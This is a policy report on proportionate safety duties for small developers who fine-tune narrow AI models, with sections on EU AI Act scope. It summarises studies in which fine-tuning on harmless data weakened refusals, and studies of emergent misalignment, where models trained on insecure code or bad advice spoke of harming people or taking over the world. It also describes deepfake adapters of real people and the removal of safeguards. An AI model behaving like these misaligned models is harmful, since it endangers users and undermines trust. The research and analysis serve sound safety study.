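# Proportionate Safety Obligations for Small Developers of Narrow AI Models

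## Small developers, narrow models and what a proportionate duty is

A narrow AI model does one job or serves one subject area, such as transcribing a single language or recognising disease on a leaf. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes two such projects. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Many narrow models come from people without a large laboratory's staff or budget.

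Governments have started to put safety duties on AI developers, and they wrote the first rules mostly with the makers of the largest models in mind. Should a hobbyist, a university group or a twelve-person firm have the same duties, lighter ones, or none? The question is complicated, partly because many of these developers modify someone else's model instead of training one from scratch.

### From base model to published adapter

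A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a fairly short program combines with the user's input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The software runs an example through the model, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process. For language models, the examples consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model has open weights if the organisation that trained it lets anyone download the file, regardless of what the licence lets them do with it.

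A base model is the model someone starts from. Some researchers reserve the term for a model that has only had its first, very large round of training, before anyone has taught it to chat or to refuse dangerous requests. Model-sharing platforms use it for any starting point, including finished chat models, which is the more useful sense for questions of duty. Fine-tuning is further training of the base model, usually on a much smaller dataset, to change what it does. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another actor developed. The organisation that trained the original is the upstream developer.

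Changing every weight takes serious hardware. A model with 8 billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and training needs several times that, because the software also keeps an error signal and running averages for each weight. A good gaming card has perhaps 24 gigabytes. The usual way round this is an adapter, a small file of extra weights, most often made by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The developer freezes the base model and trains a correction to some of its weight matrices:

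$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is a frozen matrix of, say, 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million in all. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. Since $W$ stays fixed, the developer can also compress it to half a byte per weight, which shrinks the 8-billion-weight model to about 4 gigabytes and leaves room on the card for everything else training needs.

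So one person with one graphics card proceeds roughly like this:

1. Download an open-weight base model.
2. Collect some thousands of examples of the desired behaviour.
3. Run a free training script for a few hours.
4. Upload the adapter, typically tens to hundreds of megabytes, to a host (a platform from which others download models), with a tag that names the base model.

Anyone who wants the result downloads both files and loads them together. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite. A hobbyist who already owns the graphics card may pay for little more than electricity.

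A developer can also add $BA$ into $W$ permanently and publish the full 16-gigabyte result, which then looks like a new model. Some derived models are only quantizations, which store the same weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines and are not meant to change what it does. File size is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer changed the model.

### How many models, and whose

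The main host is Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying for $12.9 billion, according to Yildirim's *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (2026). Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in autumn 2026. According to aiworld.eu's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the platform took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 to reach its first million models and 335 days to add the second. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the platform's summer survey, reports that the total grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, which is about 2,500 models a day.

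The best evidence on who makes these models comes from download counts, which are only an indirect measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) combined the platform's full download logs with information about each developer. In 2025, models from individual users accounted for 38.7% of downloads and those from companies for 37.0%. Volunteer communities had 9.6%, universities 9.2% and non-profits 5.4%. Up to 2022, the companies' share had been 69.2% and the individuals' 16.5%. Individuals' share of uploads could well be higher than 38.7%, since download figures leave out hobbyists whose adapters nobody downloads.

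There are many such adapters. Longpre and colleagues found that only 851,000 of 1.88 million models, about 45%, had reached 200 downloads by August 2025. 华尔街见闻 gives a much lower share for mid-2026, about 14%, with 85.6% of models below 200 lifetime downloads. Growth in the number of models cannot explain the gap, because the share should still be near 29% even if none of the million or so newer models had reached 200 downloads. The two counts presumably follow different rules. Both show that use is extremely concentrated, which is what matters for policy. In the later figures, 1.5% of repositories draw 99.2% of downloads. A duty on every published model would therefore fall mostly on people whose work hardly anyone uses.

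It is harder to count how many of the models derive from others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and reconstructed their family trees from the tags that uploaders add. They found 191,072 direct fine-tuning links, leaving out adapters, quantizations and merges (models that combine several parents). Their comparison of licences used 320,065 parent-and-child pairs, roughly one for every six models on the platform. Both numbers are lower bounds, because the data include a link only if the uploader declared it, and uploaders are careless with metadata. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong. By December 2026 more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*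 (2026). Most published models are probably adaptations of some kind, but the declared links do not prove it.

The trees are also more complicated than one upstream and one downstream developer. IBM's Granite 3.1, an example that Laufer and colleagues trace, has a family of 147 models across five generations. The base model has eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, and only two of the eighteen have descendants. Some other families have nearly forty generations. The person who publishes the last model in such a chain may know very little about what happened in the middle of it.

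### Small is one thing, narrow is another

A developer's size has at least three parts: staff, money and compute. These usually go together, but a university lab can have four researchers, no revenue and time on a national supercomputer. An anonymous account could belong to a developer of any size. The downstream developers that Williams and colleagues describe range from individuals to multinational corporations, so "downstream" does not mean small.

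Narrowness is a property of the model. A model can be narrow in its training data, its intended use, or its actual effects, and it can easily be narrow in one of these ways but not the others. The developer knows whether the training data is narrow. The intended use is a statement of purpose, which doesn't bind people who download the model. The actual effects depend on what the model can do and how people use it, so someone has to investigate them.

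The difference is visible in the LoRA equation, where the original weights $W$ remain in the sum after training. Someone who trains an adapter only on recipes adds a correction to a chat model that can probably still write code and translate Turkish. The model's capabilities are still mostly broad, even though the adapter's data and purpose were narrow. Fine-tuning can also have side effects outside its intended domain. Williams and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training.

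Hugging Face's trending list has examples of both mismatches between developer size and model scope. Mistral, a large, well-funded French company, appears there with a narrow model, which has 209 million parameters and forecasts time series. The list also includes a modified version of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B with "Uncensored" in its name. It comes from what looks like a personal account, so the developer is probably small, but the model is certainly not narrow, and its 1.73 million downloads are more than most companies' releases get. A rule that used "small" as a stand-in for "narrow" would misclassify both models.

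### Six kinds of duty

A legislature could place six broad kinds of obligation on these developers, according to a classification by Williams and colleagues. They wrote it with downstream developers in mind, but nothing in it requires a model to be derived from another model.

| Kind of duty | What the developer must do | Example from Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority who they are and what they plan | Register before modifying any model above a set compute threshold |
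| Documentation | Keep an up-to-date technical description | Update the upstream developer's model card to cover the changes |
| Testing | Evaluate the modified model | Produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough in its setting |
| Safeguards | Add protections against unacceptable risks | Repeat safety training if the changes altered the original safeguards |
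| Incident reporting | Pass on information about harm | Monitor, record and report safety incidents to the upstream developer |
| Internal policies | Write down how the developer will work | Keep a policy on compliance with copyright law |

(A model card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its origin, uses, tests and limits.)

These duties differ greatly in how much work they take, which isn't clear from their labels. Registration might mean filling in a ten-minute form, while a full safety case can occupy specialists for months, and "testing" can mean anything from running a short script to work on that scale. Some duties also assume things that a small developer may not have. Incident reporting requires some knowledge of what users do, but a person who publishes open weights sees only a download count and perhaps a few comments. An internal policy makes more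 sense for a firm with employees than for someone working alone.

### Proportionality as three questions

Everyone agrees that duties should be proportionate, which is a sign that the word needs a definition. In European law it has a fairly exact one. Courts and legislators put three questions to a burden, in order:

1. Does the duty serve the aim?
2. Would a lighter duty do as well?
3. Does the gain justify the burden?

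No one can answer the first question until someone has stated the aim. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, where they argue that policymakers should decide what outcome they want and then design thresholds, the cut-offs that determine whom a rule covers, to match. Williams and colleagues note that up-to-date information along the supply chain may help to prevent accidents, whereas potentially catastrophic misuse may call for extensive testing of some models. A documentation duty could therefore pass the first question if the aim is to prevent accidents but fail it if the aim is to prevent misuse, because documentation will not stop someone who intends harm.

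A heavier duty fails the second question if a lighter one would achieve the aim as well, but not if the lighter one would achieve only half as much. Williams and colleagues in effect give an example when they suggest that downstream developers might add to the upstream documentation and describe only their own changes. If a reader learns just as much from the original document plus two pages, a duty to write sixty pages from scratch is disproportionate, even if the developer could afford to write them.

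The third question is whether the harm a duty would prevent justifies its burden, and most of the real disagreement is about this. Bommasani and colleagues list a version of it first among their principles, saying that interventions should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks. The burden is easier to estimate than the harm prevented, which nobody can simply count. An hour of paperwork for each of the 530,000 models that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 would have come to about 300 working years, not including the time officials would have spent reading it. Williams and colleagues also warn that high costs could lead developers to leave the market, or to ignore the rule if they expect no enforcement. If developers ignore the rule, the honest ones still bear the costs and the public gains little.

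In this weighing, a developer's size affects the burden of a duty, while a model's narrowness affects the gain. A test that costs €5,000 is negligible for a multinational but ends a hobbyist's project, even if they publish identical files. The developer's small size does not make the file any less dangerous. A duty can prevent little harm if the model can do little, but only narrow effects limit the harm in this way. Narrow data and a narrow purpose are at best evidence of narrow effects.

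### Four invented cases

The four cases below are invented. They differ in who the developer is, what the model does and how it reaches other people.

Case A is a hobbyist who publishes a free adapter for recipes. The base model is an 8-billion-parameter chat model with open weights, and the training data comes to 10 million tokens, perhaps 25,000 recipes. Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. One pass through the data would therefore take 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or about 5 × 10^17 operations, and training only an adapter takes somewhat less. A graphics card that sustains 5 × 10^13 operations a second finishes in under three hours.

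Case B is a twelve-person firm that sells employers a fine-tuned model for ranking job applicants. The applicants' prospects depend on the ranking, but they did not choose the model and may not know it exists.

Case C is a university lab that has built a genome model, which learns patterns in DNA sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. The lab releases the weights openly so that other biologists can use them and train the model further, but anyone with harmful intentions can do the same.

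Case D is an image adapter uploaded by an anonymous account. When loaded with a general image model, it reproduces a real person's likeness. Nobody knows whether the uploader is a teenager or a business, so the developer's size is unknown. The adapter is about as narrow as a model can be, and any harm it does falls first on the person depicted.

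## How narrow models cause harm

Narrow models can cause harm in two ways. First, training on narrow data can change how a model behaves on subjects the data didn't cover. For example, an adapter trained on recipes might make a chat model more willing to answer questions about poisons. Second, the narrow ability can itself be dangerous. A model that fails at everyday writing tasks may still be very good at something that few people should be able to do. Researchers study the first kind of harm by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. To study the second, they have to find out what the model can do in its own field and what people do with it, which is usually harder.

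### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Companies that build chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This training changes only the model's weights, which fine-tuning then changes again solely to predict the new examples better. If none of those examples contains a refusal, nothing in the procedure preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this is a practical problem. They fine-tuned the chat models Llama-2-7b-Chat, from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI, on public collections of everyday instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each response for harm from 1 to 5. Both models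 became more harmful, although less so than after training on data that the researchers had chosen to do damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may lose its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

Both models are now very old, but the finding has held up well enough that later researchers mostly argue about how large and common the effect is. People can also strip a model's safeguards deliberately and at low cost, as Williams and colleagues note. Accidental loss is a different problem because the developer may not know it has happened. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think that most well-intentioned developers are in that position.

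### How often ordinary fine-tuning does this

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to measure the effect across several kinds of ordinary data. They trained LoRA adapters on four open-weight chat models, using one pass over harmless data from one of five subjects. For each of the 16 combinations of model and subject they ran, they averaged the refusal rate over seven public sets of harmful requests and compared it with the base model's. The table shows the change in percentage points, with a dash for combinations they did not run.

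| Base model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the sixteen models refuse harmful requests less often than before, with a median drop of about 25 percentage points. The subject of the training data does not reliably predict the size of the drop. Training on code barely lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate, but it lowered the smaller Llama's from 78% to 14%.

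These numbers probably overstate what a typical developer should expect. Each comes from a single run with one training recipe, and the company behind the study, Lexsi Labs, sells commercial licences for the repair software that the paper presents. Seth and colleagues also trained for only one pass, so they may have measured their models close to the point where they were least safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five harmless datasets for five passes and asked 1,840 unsafe questions after each pass. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then rarer again. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model, a Llama with 1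 billion parameters, was worse on average. Accuracy on the task was generally highest after the last pass, so most developers would publish that version.

The two teams also measured safety differently. Seth and colleagues counted refusals, while the Canadian team mainly counted answers that the classifier Llama Guard flagged as harmful. A model that responds to a dangerous question with vague, useless advice does badly on the first measure and well on the second.

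Neither measure is very reliable. Some of the Canadian team's models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions also answered safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter is unlikely to help anyone cause harm. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could change the results of a safety test. In the Seth experiments, the larger Llama with medical training refused 79.5% of the requests in one test set and 22.1% in another. The same data can also affect models very differently. In *DataShield* (2026), training on Alpaca caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5.

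Researchers trained all of these models themselves. Published fine-tunes are better evidence for policy, and their results are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). The results varied somewhat by developer. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart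 at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

Two other medical studies found only losses, but on very few models. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese over several turns of conversation, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 5.60 to 4.50, and lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's score by more. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), another medical version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did worse than its base model on every safety-related measure, including how it handled contradictions and how evenly it treated demographic groups. These three comparisons come from one model family and can't outweigh the fourteen from several families, but they show that the losses extend to skills unrelated to refusing.

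Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public Hugging Face derivatives of two small chat models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. The eight Llama derivatives scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model, and the four Qwen derivatives showed no average drop. One of the eight Llama models is Meta's original model before any chat training, included as a comparison, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. The rest include a model whose developer deliberately removed its refusals, and one derivative scored 6.2 points higher on safety than the chat model. General knowledge and reasoning fell further than safety, by 9.5 points across the eight, so part of the apparent safety damage may be damage to the model as a whole. The researchers also favoured models with good documentation, and nobody knows how the undocumented majority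 would score.

Ordinary fine-tuning commonly reduces a model's refusals, sometimes by a lot, though a fair number of models end up unchanged or safer. For the recipe adapter in Case A, the refusal rate could stay the same or fall by 40 percentage points, and the hobbyist couldn't predict which from the subject of the data or the family of the base model. The hobbyist can find out only by running the same test before and after fine-tuning.

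The choice of base model may well matter more than anything the hobbyist does to it, since changing a model that already refuses very little can't make it much less safe. In the hospital simulation, the median open-weight model broke the rules in 72.8% of cases, compared with 23.7% for models that companies offer only through their own services.

### Harms that a refusal test misses

Case B, the firm that ranks job applicants, has a different problem. Its rankings may well favour men, but employers are unlikely to ask its model for help with a bomb.

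Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant for credit decisions on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general tests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop most developers would accept. But on prompts designed to draw out unlawful discrimination in lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

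Fine-tuning made an existing problem worse. The base model was already doing badly on two thirds of the prompts, so the paper's description of this as a collapse of the model's guardrails isn't quite right. The general test missed both the existing problem and the change after fine-tuning. When a model has a sensitive use, a standard set of dangerous questions mostly tests the wrong thing.

A model that refuses less on a test has not necessarily learned anything dangerous, as Seth and colleagues point out about their own models. Beyond what the recipes teach, the recipe adapter can at worst uncover what was already in the base model.

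### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals complies with bad requests. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers even to innocent questions far outside that task. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes talked about harming people or taking over the world. A version trained on secure code did not, so something about the insecure code, rather than fine-tuning in general, had to be the cause.

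The headline rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, their paper, also reports a much larger replication.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the training with a different random seed. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10. In response to a sentence about a betrayal of trust, a large DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained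 on insecure code wrote that it would go after the person with a gun. The researchers counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one, to separate this effect from the general degradation that any fine-tuning can cause.

GPT-4o showed misalignment again. Of the 12 open models, only two showed it in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, by 3.1 and 4.4 points, and the largest Qwen3, by 1.0 and 1.2. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, while a hobbyist or small firm usually works with a model of about 8 billion. Three more models showed misalignment in one run. It also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so the developer could have stopped training before then.

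Bad advice seems to trigger emergent misalignment more effectively than insecure code does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three models that researchers trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice to produce this effect. Each model gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its subject, and the misaligned shares were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Model size offers little protection with data like this. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier work produced the effect with rank-1 adapters, in which the matrices $B$ and $A$ of the LoRA equation shrink to a single column and a single row.

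A small developer may be less likely to do this by accident than these results suggest, because all of these datasets are bad from start to finish and real ones rarely are. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which needed misaligned models for another purpose, mixed the harmful advice data half and half with ordinary chat data. Of the six resulting models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, only one showed significant misalignment, at a rate of 18%, give or take 8 points. The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data, such as response length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that apparent recovery turned out to be an artefact of how long the responses were. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

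So the hobbyist with 25,000 recipes has little to fear from emergent misalignment. A developer who scrapes medical advice from a forum, or code from repositories full of security holes, has more reason to worry, although diluted data of that kind has a much weaker effect than the data used in the experiments. Synthetic data can also transmit misalignment. Small developers often train on text that a larger model has written, and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a case where reading that text would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generate only number sequences, then removed those containing numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still pass on the misalignment.

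Nobody yet knows why narrow data has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three competing accounts. Fine-tuning may strengthen a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains, the model may be picking up on the intent that the data implies, or the cause may lie in the training process. Without an answer, it is hard to say which precautions will last. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common countermeasures made misaligned answers rarer overall, but particular contexts, some of them innocent, still triggered them. A short test could easily miss those answers. Stopping training early is not a safe general rule either. It helped with insecure code, but in the Canadian experiments on harmless data, the results were worst in the early passes.

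### Models of DNA

The second route to harm doesn't depend on side effects. The best example is a biological sequence model, such as the genome model in Case C. It can't hold a conversation, so it has no refusals to lose.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, and its partners released a DNA model called Evo 2 in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, from every domain of life. Learning to predict the next nucleotide is enough for it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, which is useful in medicine, and to write new sequences. Later in 2025, Arc and Stanford researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for a type of virus that infects only bacteria, and sixteen worked in the laboratory. Viruses like these may one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.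 The result also shows that a model with almost no general intelligence can have a serious specialist capability.

Evo 2's developers anticipated the problem and excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. As intended, the model performs poorly on those viruses. This safeguard differs from a trained refusal because the model never learned the material. The exclusion also deprives vaccine researchers of a tool. It covers only the model as released, and others can continue training it because its weights are open.

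Such a model is hard to judge mostly because a sequence on a screen is several steps away from a harmful organism. Somebody has to obtain the DNA, get it to function and grow the result, and each step takes skill and equipment that the model doesn't supply. A tool may therefore help an expert a great deal and an amateur hardly at all, whereas the worry about chatbots is roughly the opposite, that they help amateurs most. Biological tools also differ enormously, so RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated them individually in a 2025 risk index. Williams and colleagues list biological weapons among the possible risks of more capable models, but none of their examples of actual harm involves such weapons.

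For the university lab in Case C, the usual signs of a harmless project are therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless. The lab is small, its purpose is scientific and the model would fail any test of general ability, but the risk depends on which organisms are in the training data and what the model can do with them. The lab is in a good position to describe the organisms in the data and can at least start measuring what the model can do.

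### Image adapters of real people

People already publish and download image adapters for making deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos that appear to show a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the publicly downloadable models made for this purpose. Most were on Civitai, a host that specialises in image models, where uploaders can tag a model as "Celebrity". The study collected every model with that tag up to the end of 2024 and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 each. Four in five were tagged as LoRA adapters.

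The team examined 15,349 versions of two popular image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. It excluded models with very few downloads and classified the rest by their names and descriptions. Around 2,080 models were for depicting an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these roughly 2,080 models, and Hugging Face hosted 197.

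Not all the people depicted are famous. More than a thousand of the "Celebrity" models had tags pointing to Instagram, and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers there. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent. Online descriptions and tutorials suggest that someone can make an adapter with as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the same kind of card the hobbyist in Case A uses for recipes.

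It is less clear how many of these adapters people use for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and well under 1% as "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a strong reason to leave the tag off, and some descriptions hinted at such uses. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and outsiders cannot see what users generate on their own computers. One download may lead to thousands of images or to none, so the download count does not measure the number of victims. The study may also understate use, because it missed everything that people exchange in private groups.

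Even with these reservations, this is the clearest evidence that small developers' narrow models contribute to harm. The adapters fit none of the usual ideas about which models are dangerous, since they are tiny, cost almost nothing to make and have no capability that would worry a national security official. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, of which about half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. The anonymous uploader in Case D could be a one-time uploader or a prolific one.

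A before-and-after test would be pointless here, because the adapter's whole purpose is to reproduce a person's likeness. The only question is whether that person agreed to it. Lawmakers who want to stop such tools have therefore started to ban them outright, regardless of the developer's size.

### Marginal risk and the missing incidents

Many modified models exist, but Williams and colleagues found verified examples of downstream developers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", and suggested two possible reasons. It is difficult to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm, and journalists tend to report on the misuse of an AI system without asking which model it used or whether anyone had altered that model. Williams and colleagues thought it plausible that modified models were behind some of the deepfakes in the news, but they could not confirm it.

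*Deepfakes on Demand* fills much of that gap for images. It doesn't trace any particular image to a particular adapter, but each adapter is a downstream modification targeting a real person. The adapters have been downloaded nearly 15 million times, so it is implausible that nobody used them to make deepfakes. The evidence on language models has not improved as much. The 2026 studies of fine-tuning described above record how models respond to test prompts, and none of them documents an injured person. Either such injuries are rare or nobody is in a position to notice them, and the studies can't show which.

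A harm also has to be one that the model added. Marginal risk is the difference a release makes compared with what people could already do without it:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{expected harm with the release} - \text{expected harm without it}$$

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what would exist without them, and that many studies of misuse had left out this comparison. Showing that a chatbot can explain something dangerous is not enough if a search engine explains it just as well. Applying this measure is mostly a matter of deciding what would happen without the model, which depends on whose behaviour is at issue.

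Suppose the recipe adapter in Case A does lower the model's refusal rate by 25 points. This adds almost no risk of deliberate misuse, because anyone who wants dangerous answers can already download a larger chat model advertised as uncensored, as more than a million people seem to have done. The remaining risk is accidental harm to ordinary users of a cooking app built on the adapter, who weren't looking for an unsafe model and would otherwise have used the same app with its refusals intact. For example, the lost refusals may matter if a teenager asks the app about extreme dieting. The size of this risk depends on how many people use the adapter, and most published adapters have very few users.

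The adapters in Case D let users make any number of fake nude images with little skill. People could make such images with photo-editing software long before these adapters existed, but each one took skill and time. Existing uncensored chat models make the recipe adapter less harmful, but the 34,000 existing adapters don't do the same for the next one. If it depicts a woman whom none of the others depict, almost all of the harm to her is new.

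Without the hiring model in Case B, an employer would use a human recruiter or another firm's software, either of which may also be biased, so the model's marginal risk could even be negative. But a biased model that many employers buy can reject the same person at all of them, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only one employer's applicants.

The genome model in Case C is the hardest to assess, because its baseline includes public databases, older software and whatever a trained biologist already knows. The people most able to misuse the model need it least, which suggests that most releases add little risk. But the worst outcomes are so severe that a small increase in their probability could still outweigh all the other harms in this section, and any confident estimate of that increase is probably a guess.

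One serious objection to the whole approach is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a thousand developers can each add a little risk and pass the test, but together add a great deal. This objection is strong for capabilities that nobody has yet released, since the first release moves the baseline and people keep their copies of open weights. It is much weaker once the baseline has moved. For example, requiring every hobbyist to restore lost refusals would do nothing about the uncensored models that people have already saved to their own machines.

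## When EU law treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a model

A developer whose fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals has changed something that the original developer tested and described. Whether EU law then makes the fine-tuner answerable for the model depends largely on the meaning of "provider" in the AI Act, the EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which means whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

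A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give a version of it to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU also has to appoint a representative inside it. The documentation must cover any testing the provider did, but only providers of "models with systemic risk" have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

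The Act leaves its key terms vague, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the main attempt to clarify them. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so developers will face its interpretation in practice. A fine-tuner has to check whether the model is general-purpose, whether they have placed it on the EU market, and whether they changed it enough to count as its provider. If any answer is no, these rules normally don't apply to them, though other parts of the Act may.

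### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition has no numerical threshold, so the Commission's guidelines added an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or produce images or video from a text prompt. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute when the guidelines came out, and 126 more that might have.

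The figure of 10^23 comes from the Act's preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training compute reflects both measures because it is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. The Commission estimated that eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters had each taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It chose the listed media because a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and image and video generators can produce a very wide range of content.

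The Commission recognises that the criterion can be wrong in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech generates text and is well above the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines also exclude models that only upscale images, compose music or play chess. The te reo Māori speech models would presumably be excluded too, no matter how much compute their makers used. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general.

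Whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do, regardless of the developer's purpose. At this stage, that counts against the recipe adapter in Case A. The chat model underneath it took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and keeps its broad abilities, so the combination is a general-purpose model that is good at recipes.

### Free uploads and commercial activity

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. The supplier can be an individual or a company, based anywhere in the world. The European Commission gives a first upload to a public repository as one example, and it regards the uploader, not the host, as the provider.

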